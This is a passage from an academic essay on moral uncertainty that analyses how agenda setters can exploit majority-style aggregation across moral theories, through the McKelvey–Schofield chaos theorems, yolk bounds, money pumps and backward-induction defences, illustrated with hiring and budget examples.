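It is also a demanding condition, and an agent could violate it without being open to manipulation. *Agendas in Legislative Decision-Making* (Horan 2016) uses a weaker condition, which requires only that some division of the menu gives the right result. An amendment agenda with a permanently fixed order satisfies this, since one can always separate the last option from the rest. If Jason always considered applicants in alphabetical order, his choices would be arbitrary but predictable, and nobody could change them by rearranging the interviews, though someone could still do so by adding or removing applicants.

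The argument that any option will do is further weakened because the objections to each choice in a cycle need not be equally strong. If Jason hires C, 60% of his credence favours B over C. If he hires A or B, 70% of his credence favours another candidate he could have hired. The order of comparison does not reflect this difference. The argument also doesn't apply to Julia's successive agenda, in which she rejects a Condorcet winner.

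The order of comparison is most concerning when the person who sets it has an interest in the result. If Jason fills thirty similar posts and the order varies at random, he will hire about ten applicants of each kind. But a recruiter who always introduces the privileged graduate last can get a privileged graduate hired all thirty times. Jason's moral views then determine only which applicants the recruiter can choose from, and the recruiter chooses among them using a preference that Jason would never have accepted as a reason for hiring anyone. Yet because Jason made every comparison himself, he may feel that the decisions were his own.

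Drawing the order at random would remove the recruiter's influence over it but would not treat the options equally. The commander would have a 42% chance of bombing the hospital and an 8% chance of making no attack. These chances depend on which options beat which, but not on how much credence supports each verdict.

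## The chaos theorems and what they require

The recruiter who wanted Jason to hire B could propose only real applicants. An agenda setter has more freedom when the options are amounts, such as how much of a budget to spend on each of several causes, because the setter can propose any figure. Social choice theorists represent such options as points in a space, with one dimension for each thing that can vary. In two or more dimensions, a long enough series of majority comparisons can lead to almost any point in the space. This result is called the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem, after Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield.

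McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, assumed that each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. He proved that if every option loses a majority vote to some other option, a chain of majority comparisons leads from any option to any other. In the terms used for finite menus, the top cycle then contains every option. An agenda setter who knows the voters' preferences can therefore reach any option, provided the voters vote for the option they prefer in each pair.

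### How a setter leads an agent outward

Suppose a finance minister is deciding how much to change next year's budgets for foreign aid and nature conservation. She divides her credence among three views, each of which ranks proposals by how close they come to its own ideal:

- 40% in a citizens-first view, on which she should leave both budgets alone.
- 30% in a poverty view, on which she should add £1 billion to aid and nothing to conservation.
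- 30% in a nature view, on which she should add £1 billion to conservation and nothing to aid.

Each proposal is a pair of numbers, with the change in aid first and the change in conservation second, in billions of pounds. The three ideals are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The minister's current plan is to raise both budgets by £0.3 billion, or (0.3, 0.3).

The setter can move her by using mirror images. If a proposal is reflected across the line through two of the ideals, each of those ideals is as far from the mirror image as from the original, so the two views rank them equally. A proposal that stops just short of the mirror image is slightly nearer to both ideals, so both views rank it above the original. As with Jason's three theories, any two views outvote the third.

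The three lines are y = 0, x = 0 and x + y = 1. Reflecting the current plan in each line in turn would move it from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.3, −0.3), then (−0.3, −0.3), then (1.3, 1.3). The table shows proposals that stop just short of each reflection, followed by the setter's real target of raising both budgets by £1 billion.

| Proposal | Distance from citizens-first ideal | Distance from poverty ideal | Distance from nature ideal | Credence favouring it over the previous proposal |
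|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.424 | 0.762 | 0.762 | – |
| (0.3, −0.29) | 0.417 | 0.758 | 1.324 | 70% |
| (−0.29, −0.29) | 0.410 | 1.322 | 1.322 | 70% |
| (1.28, 1.28) | 1.810 | 1.310 | 1.310 | 60% |
| (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

Views holding at least 60% of the minister's credence favoured each change, yet all three views rank the final plan below the one she started with, so the final plan is dominated.

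The setter can also keep going. Three more reflections take her from about (1.3, 1.3) to about (2.3, 2.3), and each further round adds about £1 billion to both figures, without limit. Once her current plan is farther from all three ideals than the target is, the target wins unanimously.

### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

The same idea works with more voters. Miller (2014) gives a short proof for an odd number of voters in two dimensions in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. If every option can be beaten, then each one loses to some option farther from the centre of the voters' ideals. The setter can repeat such moves until the current option is much farther out than the target. The target then wins, because an option always beats those that lie far enough beyond it.

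Preferences do not have to depend on distance either. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumes only that each voter's preferences have a continuous numerical representation and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. Under these conditions, virtually all points generally belong to one cycle, including points that every voter ranks below some other point. The result also holds for strong simple games, voting rules in which, for any group of voters, either the group or everyone outside it can decide the outcome. Weighting theories by credence gives a rule of this kind unless some set of theories has exactly half the credence.

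Schofield (1978), in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games*, studied paths that move continuously instead of jumping. Miller warns that people often confuse his result with McKelvey's. McKelvey's setter has to jump across lines like those in the minister's case. A continuous path loses its majority when it reaches such a line, so in two dimensions it stays essentially within the *Pareto set*, the set of undominated options.

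For the minister, the Pareto set is the triangle with the three ideals as its corners. Small steps can take her from any point inside it to any other, but not across an edge. At the edge between the citizens-first and poverty ideals, for example, a small step outward takes her farther from the nature ideal and from at least one of the other two. So a setter limited to small steps could make her plan lopsided, but could not lead her to spend £1 billion more on both budgets.

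This protection depends on the space having only two dimensions. In *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983), Schofield found that with an odd number of voters and three dimensions, the space almost always divides into a finite number of regions, and voting can lead from any point in a region to any other point in it. With four or more dimensions there is only one region. With an even number of voters, each result requires one more dimension. A decision about four budgets would therefore give a patient setter more freedom than a decision about two.

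### When an option is undefeated

McKelvey's theorem does not apply if some option is undefeated, so its scope depends on how often that happens. In two dimensions, a *median line* is a line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With an odd number of voters, an option is undefeated if and only if every median line passes through it. If a median line misses the option, a majority of the voters would prefer to move toward that line.

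The minister has no undefeated option, because the three edges of her triangle are all median lines and don't meet at a single point. If the three ideals lay along one line, the middle one would be undefeated, as in the single-peaked case.

With more voters, the test leads to a symmetry condition that Charles Plott published in 1967. Suppose that the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal. Then an option is undefeated only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters' ideals can be paired so that the option lies on the straight line between the two ideals in each pair. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, shows that slightly moving one voter's ideal in such an arrangement can leave no undefeated option.

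*Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar 1980) extends Plott's condition to voters spread continuously over the space. The voters who want to move in any range of directions must exactly balance those who want to move in the opposite range. An agent might resemble such an electorate if, for example, it spread its credence over every possible discount rate for harms to future people.

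For some time, researchers disagreed about how many dimensions it takes to eliminate undefeated options. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that proofs by Schofield and McKelvey about these numbers were incorrect. Saari then derived exact answers for rules under which q of the n voters must favour a change. An undefeated option at some voter's ideal can survive small changes in preferences only if there are at most 2q − n dimensions. Under simple majority rule, this limit is one dimension for an odd number of voters and two for an even number, as in Schofield's 1983 paper. The error Banks found does not affect McKelvey's 1976 theorem, because that theorem concerns what happens once there is no undefeated option.

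Saari explains the formula 2q − n by counting the voters that a losing side must win over. If seven of nine voters have to agree, a losing side of two needs 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 more. Each new issue gives the losing side something to offer one more voter.

### Why unequal credences matter

These results about dimensions weight every voter equally, but an agent rarely has equal credence in all its theories. Unequal credences can make an undefeated option much more robust. Suppose one theory has 40% of the credence and its ideal at (0, 0), while four others have 15% each and ideals at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Plott's condition holds. Moving the last ideal to (0.1, −1) breaks the symmetry, and three of the smaller theories now prefer some of the same options to (0, 0). They have only 45% of the credence, so (0, 0) is still undefeated. If every theory had 20%, the three would have 60% and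 could defeat it.

In this example, the theory with 40% decides every comparison. The option nearer to (0, 0) wins, because at most three of the other theories can favour the farther one. The exception in McKelvey's theorem is therefore easier to meet than Plott's condition suggests, provided the agent's favourite theory is also a compromise among the rest. The minister's favourite view also has 40%, but the other two views, which together have 60%, can both favour a change that it opposes.

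Unequal credences can also remove stability. If four theories have 25% each and their ideals are the corners of a convex four-sided figure, the point where the diagonals cross is undefeated, because no alternative can win more than half of the credence. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, find that with an even number of voters, at least four, and a single undefeated option inside the space, a finite series of majority steps leads to that option from anywhere, even though it need not beat every other option directly. But the stability in the four-theory case depends on ties. If the credences are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% in order around the figure, the first two theories together have 51% and can defeat the crossing point.

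Requiring a supermajority can also guarantee an undefeated option. Grofman and Feld explain that a threshold above two-thirds does so in two dimensions, and one above three-quarters does so in three. In the minister's case, a two-thirds threshold would give her citizens-first view a veto, so the only undefeated plan would be to leave both budgets unchanged.

### Why moving inward is easier

A setter's power grows gradually, although Plott's and McKelvey's results together seem to imply a sudden jump. In those results, majority rule is orderly if the ideals are perfectly balanced, but after the slightest disturbance a setter can lead the voters anywhere. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show that the setter's power grows in line with the size of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If there is a Condorcet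 winner, the yolk shrinks to that point.

With three voters, none of whom has half the votes, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by their ideals. The minister's yolk has its centre at about (0.293, 0.293) and a radius r of about 0.293.

An option beats any other option that lies more than 2r farther from the yolk's centre. For an option at distance d from the centre, the mirror image in a median line is farthest from the centre when that line touches the far side of the yolk, at right angles to the line from the option to the centre. The median line is then d + r from the option, so the mirror image is 2d + 2r from the option. The centre lies between the two, at distance d from the option, so the mirror image is d + 2r from the centre. Each step can thus take the agent at most 2r farther from the centre, and k steps at most 2kr.

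Moves toward the centre are not limited in this way. A single proposal can bring the voters inside the yolk from any option outside it, and to the exact centre from any option more than 2r from the centre. Feld and colleagues also prove that a setter can always reach an option closer to the centre than the current one in at most two steps.

Even for the minister, moving outward takes far more comparisons than moving back. One comparison can bring her from an increase of £10 billion in both budgets back to the centre of the yolk. Getting from her original plan to that increase would take at least 24, since each comparison can move her outward by at most £0.586 billion. The mirror construction takes 30 and would require her to accept a plan to cut both budgets by about £9.3 billion along the way.

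Outward paths tend to swing back and forth like this because the options farthest out that can beat the current one usually lie on the opposite side of the yolk. Limiting how far each proposal can move from the current option therefore weakens the setter considerably. Feld and colleagues calculate that, with a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6 units per move, the setter can gain at most 0.58 units in one step from 10 units out, compared with 2 without the limit. From 30 units out, the maximum is 0.2.

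Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in practice, so they think agenda processes will usually produce central outcomes. This is less reassuring for an agent with only a few theories. If voters have equal weight and their ideals are evenly spaced around a circle, the yolk's radius is about 17% of the circle's with nine voters, but 50% with three. The minister's yolk covers more than half of her triangle. The yolk would be smaller if her theories' ideals were closer to a line. If the nature view's ideal were (0.5, 0.1) instead of (0, 1), for example, the radius would fall to about 0.05.

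The minister's original plan was also almost exactly at the centre of her yolk, yet three comparisons were enough to lead her to a plan that all her views ranked below the original. The yolk limits how far the setter can move her in a given number of steps, but even a short move can matter a great deal morally.

### Whether moral rankings are continuous

A merely ordinal theory can satisfy McKelvey's assumptions if its ranking is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in either of two options never reverses a strict preference between them.

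Many moral rankings are not continuous. For example, a theory might rank plans by expected lives saved and use cost only to break ties. If two plans would save the same number of lives, the cheaper one ranks higher, but the ranking reverses if the more expensive plan would save even a tiny fraction of a life more in expectation. A theory that sorts acts into kinds, such as lies and broken promises, may not allow for gradual change.

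Other theories only separate permitted acts from forbidden ones and treat all permitted acts as equally good. Such a theory doesn't affect comparisons between permitted options, and this can remove the conditions for chaos. Suppose the minister's citizens-first view were of this kind and permitted every plan under discussion. If the poverty view had 35% of her credence and the nature view 25%, the poverty view would win every comparison on which the two disagreed, so no plan would defeat its ideal.

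Theories may also leave some options unranked. Under one moral theory, more aid might be an improvement even with a slight cut to conservation, but unranked against the status quo if the cut is larger. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, show that such gaps in ranking can make majority rule stable. They measure how far a change can turn away from a voter's preferred direction and still count as an improvement. If that angle is less than 45° for every voter, an undefeated option exists in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the limit is 60°.

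An equilateral triangle shows where the 60° figure comes from. Seen from the centre, the three ideals lie 120° apart. If each theory favours only changes within 60° of its own ideal's direction, no two theories favour the same change. But the minister's views favour any small change within 90° of their ideals' directions, so their preferences overlap. The result helps only if moral theories leave that many trade-offs unranked, and offers no protection if they rank every budget.

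### Whether absolute prohibitions protect the agent

An absolute prohibition also breaks continuity, since a tiny change can turn a permitted option into one the theory ranks below every permitted alternative. McKelvey's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a setter can reach every option when some theories contain prohibitions. If theories with more than half the credence share the prohibition, the agent will never move from a permitted option to a forbidden one.

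But the agent may still be open to manipulation among the permitted options. Suppose all three of the minister's views forbid cutting either budget. The route in the table is now closed, because it passes through cuts. The setter can instead start from the same plan, (0.3, 0.3), and make these three proposals:

1. Raise only the conservation budget, by £0.4 billion. The citizens-first and nature views favour this, with 70% of the credence.
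2. Leave both budgets alone. The citizens-first and poverty views favour this, with 70%.
3. Raise both budgets by £0.99 billion. The poverty and nature views favour this, with 60%.

Every proposal is permitted, and none looks bizarre. Yet all three views rank the last proposal below the minister's original plan. Her prohibitions would protect her here only if they ruled out a proposal the setter needs.

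### Whether the options form a continuum

The setter also needs suitable options to propose along the way. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) includes this condition when it states the theorem, under which any policy can win "given the addition of an appropriate set of intermediate policies." Some moral choices offer few such options. Jason cannot hire someone halfway between A and B, and a judge has no verdict between conviction and acquittal.

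Even when options can vary, the setter needs fine enough gradations. If the minister could change budgets only by whole billions, leaving both alone would beat every other plan. If she could change them by half a billion, a cycle would appear:

- Raising both by £0.5 billion beats leaving both alone, by 60% to 40%.
- Raising only aid by £0.5 billion beats raising both, by 70% to 30%.
- Leaving both alone beats raising only aid, by 70% to 30%.

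Money, time and risk usually come in fine gradations, so decisions about how to divide them are especially exposed. Take a donor with three theories, none of which has half of their credence. Each theory cares only about how much money its own favoured cause receives. The donor plans to divide the money equally, and a setter makes three proposals:

| Proposal | Cause 1 | Cause 2 | Cause 3 | Unspent | Theories in favour |
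|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | – |
| First | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 and 2 |
| Second | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1 and 3 |
| Third | 0% | 1% | 2% | 97% | 2 and 3 |

The donor ends up keeping 97% of the money, although all three theories prefer the original plan. Requiring the donor to spend everything would rule out the third proposal, but the setter could still stop after the second and give 99% to a single cause.

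This example also shows how much the protection the yolk gives depends on preferences being based on distance. Feld and colleagues have a "strong intuition" that their results extend to more general preferences. The general pattern may well extend that far, but the donor's theories have no ideal in the middle of the range, and each will accept almost any loss to the other causes for a tiny gain to its own.

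### Whether an agent would accept so many proposals

Leading an agent to a distant option may take dozens of comparisons, and most people would become suspicious of an adviser who alternated between proposing large increases and large cuts. This is a strong objection to the claim that a setter could reach every option in practice. It is a weaker objection to claims of more modest manipulation, because the minister and the donor each reached a dominated option after only three proposals.

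The setter also relies on very small improvements. The first step in the table brings the minister only 0.007 nearer to the citizens-first ideal and 0.004 nearer to the poverty ideal. Feld and colleagues point out that a setter loses power if voters won't abandon the current option for one they barely prefer. A morally uncertain agent may struggle to use this defence if its theories are merely ordinal.

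The agent could instead look at how much the options themselves differ. Grofman and Feld show that the centre of the yolk beats every option at least 2r away, so only a closer option can beat it. If the minister refused to consider any plan less than £0.6 billion away from her current one, measured in a straight line, no plan she considered could beat (0.3, 0.3). But she would also turn down small changes that all her views favoured, and the rule would not help if she began far from the centre.

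A simpler safeguard is to end with a comparison against the original plan. Feld and colleagues note that British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo last, so whatever replaces it must beat it directly. Under this rule, the minister would reject the £1 billion increases, and the donor would return to an equal split. But the setter could still choose among the plans that beat the original. With a single proposal, the minister would keep the extra £0.3 billion for aid but cut conservation by £0.29 billion, and theories holding 70% of her credence would favour the change.

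## Money pumps against an agent divided between moral theories

The minister and the donor both ended up with plans that all their theories ranked below the originals, but the setter relied on budgets that could be adjusted in small steps. A setter can produce the same result with four fixed options and three comparisons. The method comes from the *money pump*, a sequence of offers that leaves the agent with a dominated option even though each offer is acceptable by the agent's own preferences.

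### The classic money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) describes a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the extra prestige outweighs the $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

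The department head knows this. For $25, the head lets Mr. S. exchange the assistant professorship for the associate one, and for another $25 he can have the full professorship. The head then points out that Mr. S. prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, and offers to switch him back for a third $25. If Mr. S. accepts, he is back where he started and $75 poorer.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a version in which the agent pays only once. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. It trades A for C and then C for B, both for free, and finally trades B for A−, which is A minus a small payment. Gustafsson calls A− a *souring* of A, meaning the same option made worse in one respect that the agent cares about, which need not be money.

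A money pump is meant to expose a fault in the agent's preferences, so the loss can be tiny. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes a similar remark by the philosopher David Lewis about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose whatever happens. Lewis thought that holding contradictory opinions about the same transaction was irrational, even though few bookmakers try to exploit people this way and one can refuse to deal with them.

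If exploitation is only an illustration, the argument might not need it. Davidson and his co-authors observed that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among all three posts, because whichever one he picks, he prefers another. Gustafsson's 2013 argument relies on this point alone. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. In an example from John Broome, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home looks cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome.

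Levy's reply also works for Jason. Jason's pairwise verdicts form a cycle, but My Favourite Option still picks C when he considers all three applicants together, so the one-shot argument has little force against him. An argument based on a sequence of offers is harder to dismiss, because each choice is between only two options.

### A pump built from moral theories

Gustafsson mentions a dedicated democrat who prefers whichever of two options most of the public prefers. The democrat's preferences therefore form a cycle whenever the majority's do.

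Gustafsson and Olle Torpman put moral theories in the place of the public in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). Their target is My Favourite Option. (Gustafsson later raised a related problem for My Favourite Theory itself.) The agent has credence 1/3 in each of three theories, which rank three acts as follows:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | a1 | a3 | a2 |
| Middle | a3 | a2 | a1 |
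| Worst | a2 | a1 | a3 |

The agent applies My Favourite Option to one pair at a time. It first chooses a2 over a1, because T2 and T3 rank a2 higher. It then chooses a3 over a2, because T1 and T2 rank a3 higher. Finally, it exchanges a3 for a slightly worsened version of a1, because T1 and T3 favour the exchange. All three theories rank this version below the original a1, which the agent could have chosen at the start.

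The case is easier to follow as a list of four options. Write A for a1, B for a3, C for a2, and D for the worsened a1, which is A with a small moral sacrifice added:

- T1: A, D, B, C
- T2: B, C, A, D
- T3: C, A, D, B

Without D, these are the rankings that Jason's three theories give his applicants. Suppose D means hiring A, the single mother, and paying the recruiter a £200 fee out of money the company would otherwise have given to a children's hospital. All three theories count the fee as a small moral loss. Jason is about to hire A when the recruiter makes three offers:

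| Jason's current choice | Offer | Theories in favour | Theory against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | T2 and T3 | T1 |
| C | B | T1 and T2 | T3 |
| B | D | T1 and T3 | T2 |

If the theories are equally credible, those favoring each offer hold two-thirds of the total credence. With Jason's credences, the figures are 70%, 60% and 70%. He ends up hiring the single mother, as he was about to do before the offers, but the hospital has lost £200.

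Each theory favours two of the offers and opposes one. On T1's ranking, moving from A to C drops Jason from first place to last, and each later move raises him by one place. The other two rankings also give two rises of one place and one fall of three, in a different order, so Jason finishes one place lower on all three rankings. Pairwise comparison depends only on how much credence favours each move, regardless of how many places he rises or falls.

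My Favourite Option would never select D from all four options, because no theory ranks D first. But Jason ends up with D when he applies the same rule to one pair at a time.

The recruiter doesn't have to bring back, on the same terms, anyone Jason has rejected, so the sequence A, C, B, D is an ordinary amendment agenda. Only two of the 24 possible orders leave Jason with D: this one and C, A, B, D. A random order would therefore leave him with D about 8% of the time, but a recruiter who chooses the order can make it happen every time.

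### Losing control and losing value

The recruiter used the order of the interviews to get B hired. One of Jason's theories ranks B first, so he would endorse that choice if he came to believe that theory. The objection was that the recruiter's preferences had settled a question on which Jason's theories disagreed.

Ending up with D is a different harm, because Jason's theories do not disagree about D and A. However he divided his credence among the three, D would never be a better choice than A. MacAskill and colleagues accept a principle that covers this case: if some of an agent's theories rank one option above another, and the rest rank them equally, the first option is more appropriate. The principle doesn't compare stakes between theories, so it applies even when the theories are merely ordinal.

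The pump also weakens Nehring, Pivato and Puppe's defence of majority rule. They accept any member of the top cycle when the majority's verdicts are inconsistent, and D is in the top cycle because A beats D, D beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their test even allows the ranking D, B, C, A, which puts D above A although no theory does. One could ban dominated options, but an agent who looks only at the current pair would not notice that D is dominated.

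MacAskill and his co-authors acknowledge that their own rules can produce cyclic choices across different menus, and they consider the worry that an agent might therefore end up with a strictly worse version of A. They call such arguments "of dubious cogency", citing Arif Ahmed's work on how agents with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation. They also treat whether an agent should look ahead as a separate question from which rule it should use on a single menu. That separation is reasonable, but it means the rule alone doesn't protect an agent who chooses from each menu without looking ahead.

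### What the pumper gains

In the classic case, the department head makes $25 on each exchange. Gustafsson thinks it matters that the exploiter gets something for nothing. He does not think that ending up with a worse option always shows irrationality, because an infinite series of offers can lead even an agent with clearly rational preferences to a worse option.

A moral sacrifice may or may not benefit the pumper. Jason's recruiter gains £200. Another pumper, such as a polluting firm that would like Jason to drop a complaint, might want the sacrifice itself. Sometimes nobody gains, because the options happen to arrive in an unlucky order. Nobody exploits Jason in that case, but he still ends up with a dominated option after three offers. His cyclic verdicts still cause the loss, because an agent who accepted only improvements on a single consistent ranking could never end a finite sequence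 of offers with an option ranked below its starting one.

Mr. S. will probably notice that he is losing his own money, but Jason may never notice his loss, because it falls on a hospital and each of his decisions looked like an improvement.

The losses can also grow, because Jason cannot recover the spent £200 by choosing a different applicant. It therefore does not affect later comparisons, and C beats A again. If the recruiter charged £200 for every change of mind, fifty changes would use up a £10,000 donation. This assumes that no charge is large enough to reverse a verdict and that losses common to both options do not change the theories' rankings.

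### What the pump assumes

The sacrifice must be small enough that D still beats B. Gustafsson defends the corresponding premise for preferences by arguing that anyone who prefers X to Y does so by some margin, so a slight enough worsening of X leaves it preferable to Y. Theories don't have to measure value for D to beat B. T1 and T3 only have to rank D between A and B, which ordinal theories can do. T2 already ranks B above A, so it doesn't matter how bad the sacrifice is according to T2.

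It can be hard to find something that counts as a loss under every theory. A broken promise that harms nobody doesn't matter under a simple form of utilitarianism, while under a stricter theory there may be no trivial violations. Slight pain, or money diverted from a hospital, is a safer choice for the pumper. If the sacrifice makes no difference under one theory, D is no longer strictly dominated, but it is still worse under some theories and better under none.

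Even the smallest available sacrifice may be too large for the agent to accept. Gustafsson suggests attaching only a chance of the loss, so the exploitation would no longer be certain. This would not work against a theory that forbids any risk of the wrong in question.

Jason's credences must also stay constant. Suppose he became convinced of T3 before the first offer, T2 before the second and T1 before the third. He would accept all three offers and end up with D, but because of his changes of mind rather than a cycle. Davidson and colleagues likewise said they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind about the posts after his first two choices.

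Jason might try to escape the pump by changing his credences on purpose. Gustafsson answers the similar proposal about preferences by saying that if an agent has to give them up to avoid exploitation, the argument against them has succeeded. Deliberate revision is even less attractive for credences, because Jason would have to raise his credence in one theory to at least half, and a recruiter's offer is no evidence that any moral theory is true.

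The pump also assumes that Jason judges each offer as if it were the last choice he would make, which decision theorists call *myopic choice*. Looking ahead would protect him from this sequence of offers, but *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump aimed at agents who do look ahead. Ahmed disputes that such agents must be exploitable.

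Gustafsson adds that a convincing pump cannot depend on the exploiter knowing more than the agent, because losing to someone better informed need not be irrational. If Jason does not know that D is coming, the recruiter can still harm him, but that harm is weaker evidence against his way of choosing.

### Whether an option's history makes it a different option

The argument treats hiring A as the same option whether Jason hires her at once or after considering the others. If these were different options, the cycle might disappear. For example, staying at home seems cowardly to Maurice when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home is a different option in each case, his preferences contain no cycle.

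Davidson and his co-authors used a similar device to defend the requirement that preferences be consistent. They said that if someone values x differently at a later time, x at that time is a different alternative. But Levy, following Broome, points out that if one could always divide options more finely, no preferences would count as cyclic, and the requirement would rule nothing out. Gustafsson therefore proposes limiting such divisions by counting two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

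An agent divided among moral theories can ask whether any of its theories ranks an option differently because of what happened earlier. Sometimes one will. For example, if Jason has already promised C the job, hiring B now means breaking a promise, so it is not quite the same option as before.

This limits how a pumper can operate, but it doesn't stop the pump. The recruiter can make all three offers in one meeting, before Jason has promised anyone anything. The order in which he and the recruiter discuss the names doesn't matter under any of his theories.

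### Whether remembering earlier offers helps

Most people would eventually notice what the department head was doing. Levy reports Frederic Schick's suggestion that Mr. S. could "get the drift" and refuse further offers. Dalcy raises a similar objection in the forum post *Money Pump Arguments Assume Memoryless Agents*, arguing that Gustafsson assumes agents have no memory when he assumes that the rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

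But the assumption is compatible with a perfect memory. It is only that a lost opportunity is not itself a reason to choose differently now. When the recruiter offers D, Jason may remember that he could have hired A without the fee. If he can no longer do that, he must choose between B and D, and D is still better according to T1 and T3. Gustafsson treats the lost opportunity as a sunk cost, which should not stop anyone from accepting an improvement.

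If Jason can still hire A without the fee, his memory lets him compare D with A and choose A, as all three theories recommend. But he would still be vulnerable to another offer of C.

If A is no longer available without the fee, Jason could refuse any option dominated by one he has given up. He would then reject D and keep B. This is better in one respect, because B is not dominated. But he would be rejecting an option that T1 and T3 both rank above B, for a reason that counts in neither theory. The rule protects Jason from the fee, but a recruiter who wanted B hired all along could still get that result by controlling the order of the choices.

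### Whether the path itself can matter

A reply to Dalcy's post distinguishes liking to go in cycles from preferring one state to another. Someone who likes the cycling gets something for their money. Jason might care about how he reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself, but changing his mind about applicants has no value under his theories, so he gets nothing for the hospital's £200.

There are better reasons for caring about the path. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. Once the coin has landed in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give it to Abigail, so the earlier toss seems to matter. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that the toss matters because Abigail getting the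 treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

Many moral theories give weight to fairness, promises and consent, so this reply is more available to Jason than to Mr. S. A virtue theory might hold that going along with a manipulative recruiter is shameful. If T1 ranked D below B for that reason, only T3 would favour the last offer, and Jason would refuse it.

Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about being money pumped, and he acknowledges that this substantially restricts what people may prefer. This restriction is harder to defend when applied to moral theories. If Jason finds the virtue theory credible, he has to take its ranking as it is, even if a decision theorist would call the same ranking irrational as a personal preference.

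But this protection works only if the manipulation is bad enough, according to T1 or T3, to make D worse than B. If the offers arrived in the same order by chance, there would be no manipulation, and Jason would still end up with D.

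## Whether planning ahead protects the agent

Jason ends up with D because he judges each of the recruiter's offers as if it were the last. Suppose instead that he knows the whole list in advance and, before each choice, works out what he would do later. Decision theorists call this *backward induction* because the reasoning starts from the final choice.

The recruiter's sequence starts with A (hiring the single mother) and then introduces C, B and D (hiring her and taking £200 from the hospital). Jason can reason as follows:

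1. In the last comparison, D would replace B but would lose to A or C.
2. In the second comparison, taking B would therefore lead to D. Keeping C would lead to C, which beats D by 70% to 30%, so he would keep C. If he still had A, he would keep A for the same kind of reason.
3. In the first comparison, keeping A would therefore lead to A, and taking C would lead to C. C beats A by 70% to 30%.

He hires C, and the hospital keeps its money.

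Having a plan does not by itself protect the agent. Gustafsson describes *naive choice*, in which an agent picks an acceptable plan without asking whether it will follow that plan. A naive Jason might plan to stop at B, accept C and then B, and finally discover that D beats B.

### What foresight rules out in an amendment agenda

When the agent looks ahead, we can quickly find the result of an amendment agenda by working through the list from last to first. We mark the last option, then each earlier option that beats every option already marked. The final option marked wins. In the recruiter's sequence, we mark D, skip B because it loses to D, mark C because it beats D, and skip A because it loses to C, so C wins.

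One option *covers* another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers. Nicholas Miller introduced the set in 1980, and Christian Tarsney has since used it in a decision rule for moral uncertainty. In Jason's case, D beats only B, and A beats both D and B, so A covers D. Nothing covers A, B or C, so they form the uncovered set.

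A covered option cannot win an amendment agenda if the agent looks ahead. Let D be the covered option and A an option that covers it, so A beats D and everything D beats. Suppose A comes after D on the list. If A gets a mark, D gets none because it loses to A. If A gets no mark, some marked option beats A. That option also beats D, because D beats only things that A beats, so D gets no mark. Now suppose A comes before D. If D is the most recently marked option when the agent reaches A, then D beats all the other marked options. A beats D and all of those options, so it takes the lead from D. If another option has already taken the lead from D, D can no longer win.

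When every theory ranks one option above another, the better option covers the worse one, since any theory that ranks the worse option above a third also ranks the better one above it. An agent with foresight therefore never ends an amendment agenda with an option that another option on the list dominates. The finance minister could not be led from her original plan to the £1 billion increases if she knew the whole list and her original plan was on it.

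Foresight also limits how far a setter can move the minister from the centre of her yolk. A plan beats any other that is more than two yolk radii farther from the centre than it is, so a plan more than four radii out can beat only plans that are more than two radii out. The centre beats all of those, so it covers the distant plan. If the centre is on the list, the minister's final plan will be within about £1.17 billion of it.

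In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981, later version published in 1984), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast concluded that how an agenda is constructed constrains what a majority can choose, even when all the voters act strategically. In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) found the exact conditions an option must meet to win under an amendment agenda when voters look ahead, and showed that some uncovered options may not meet them.

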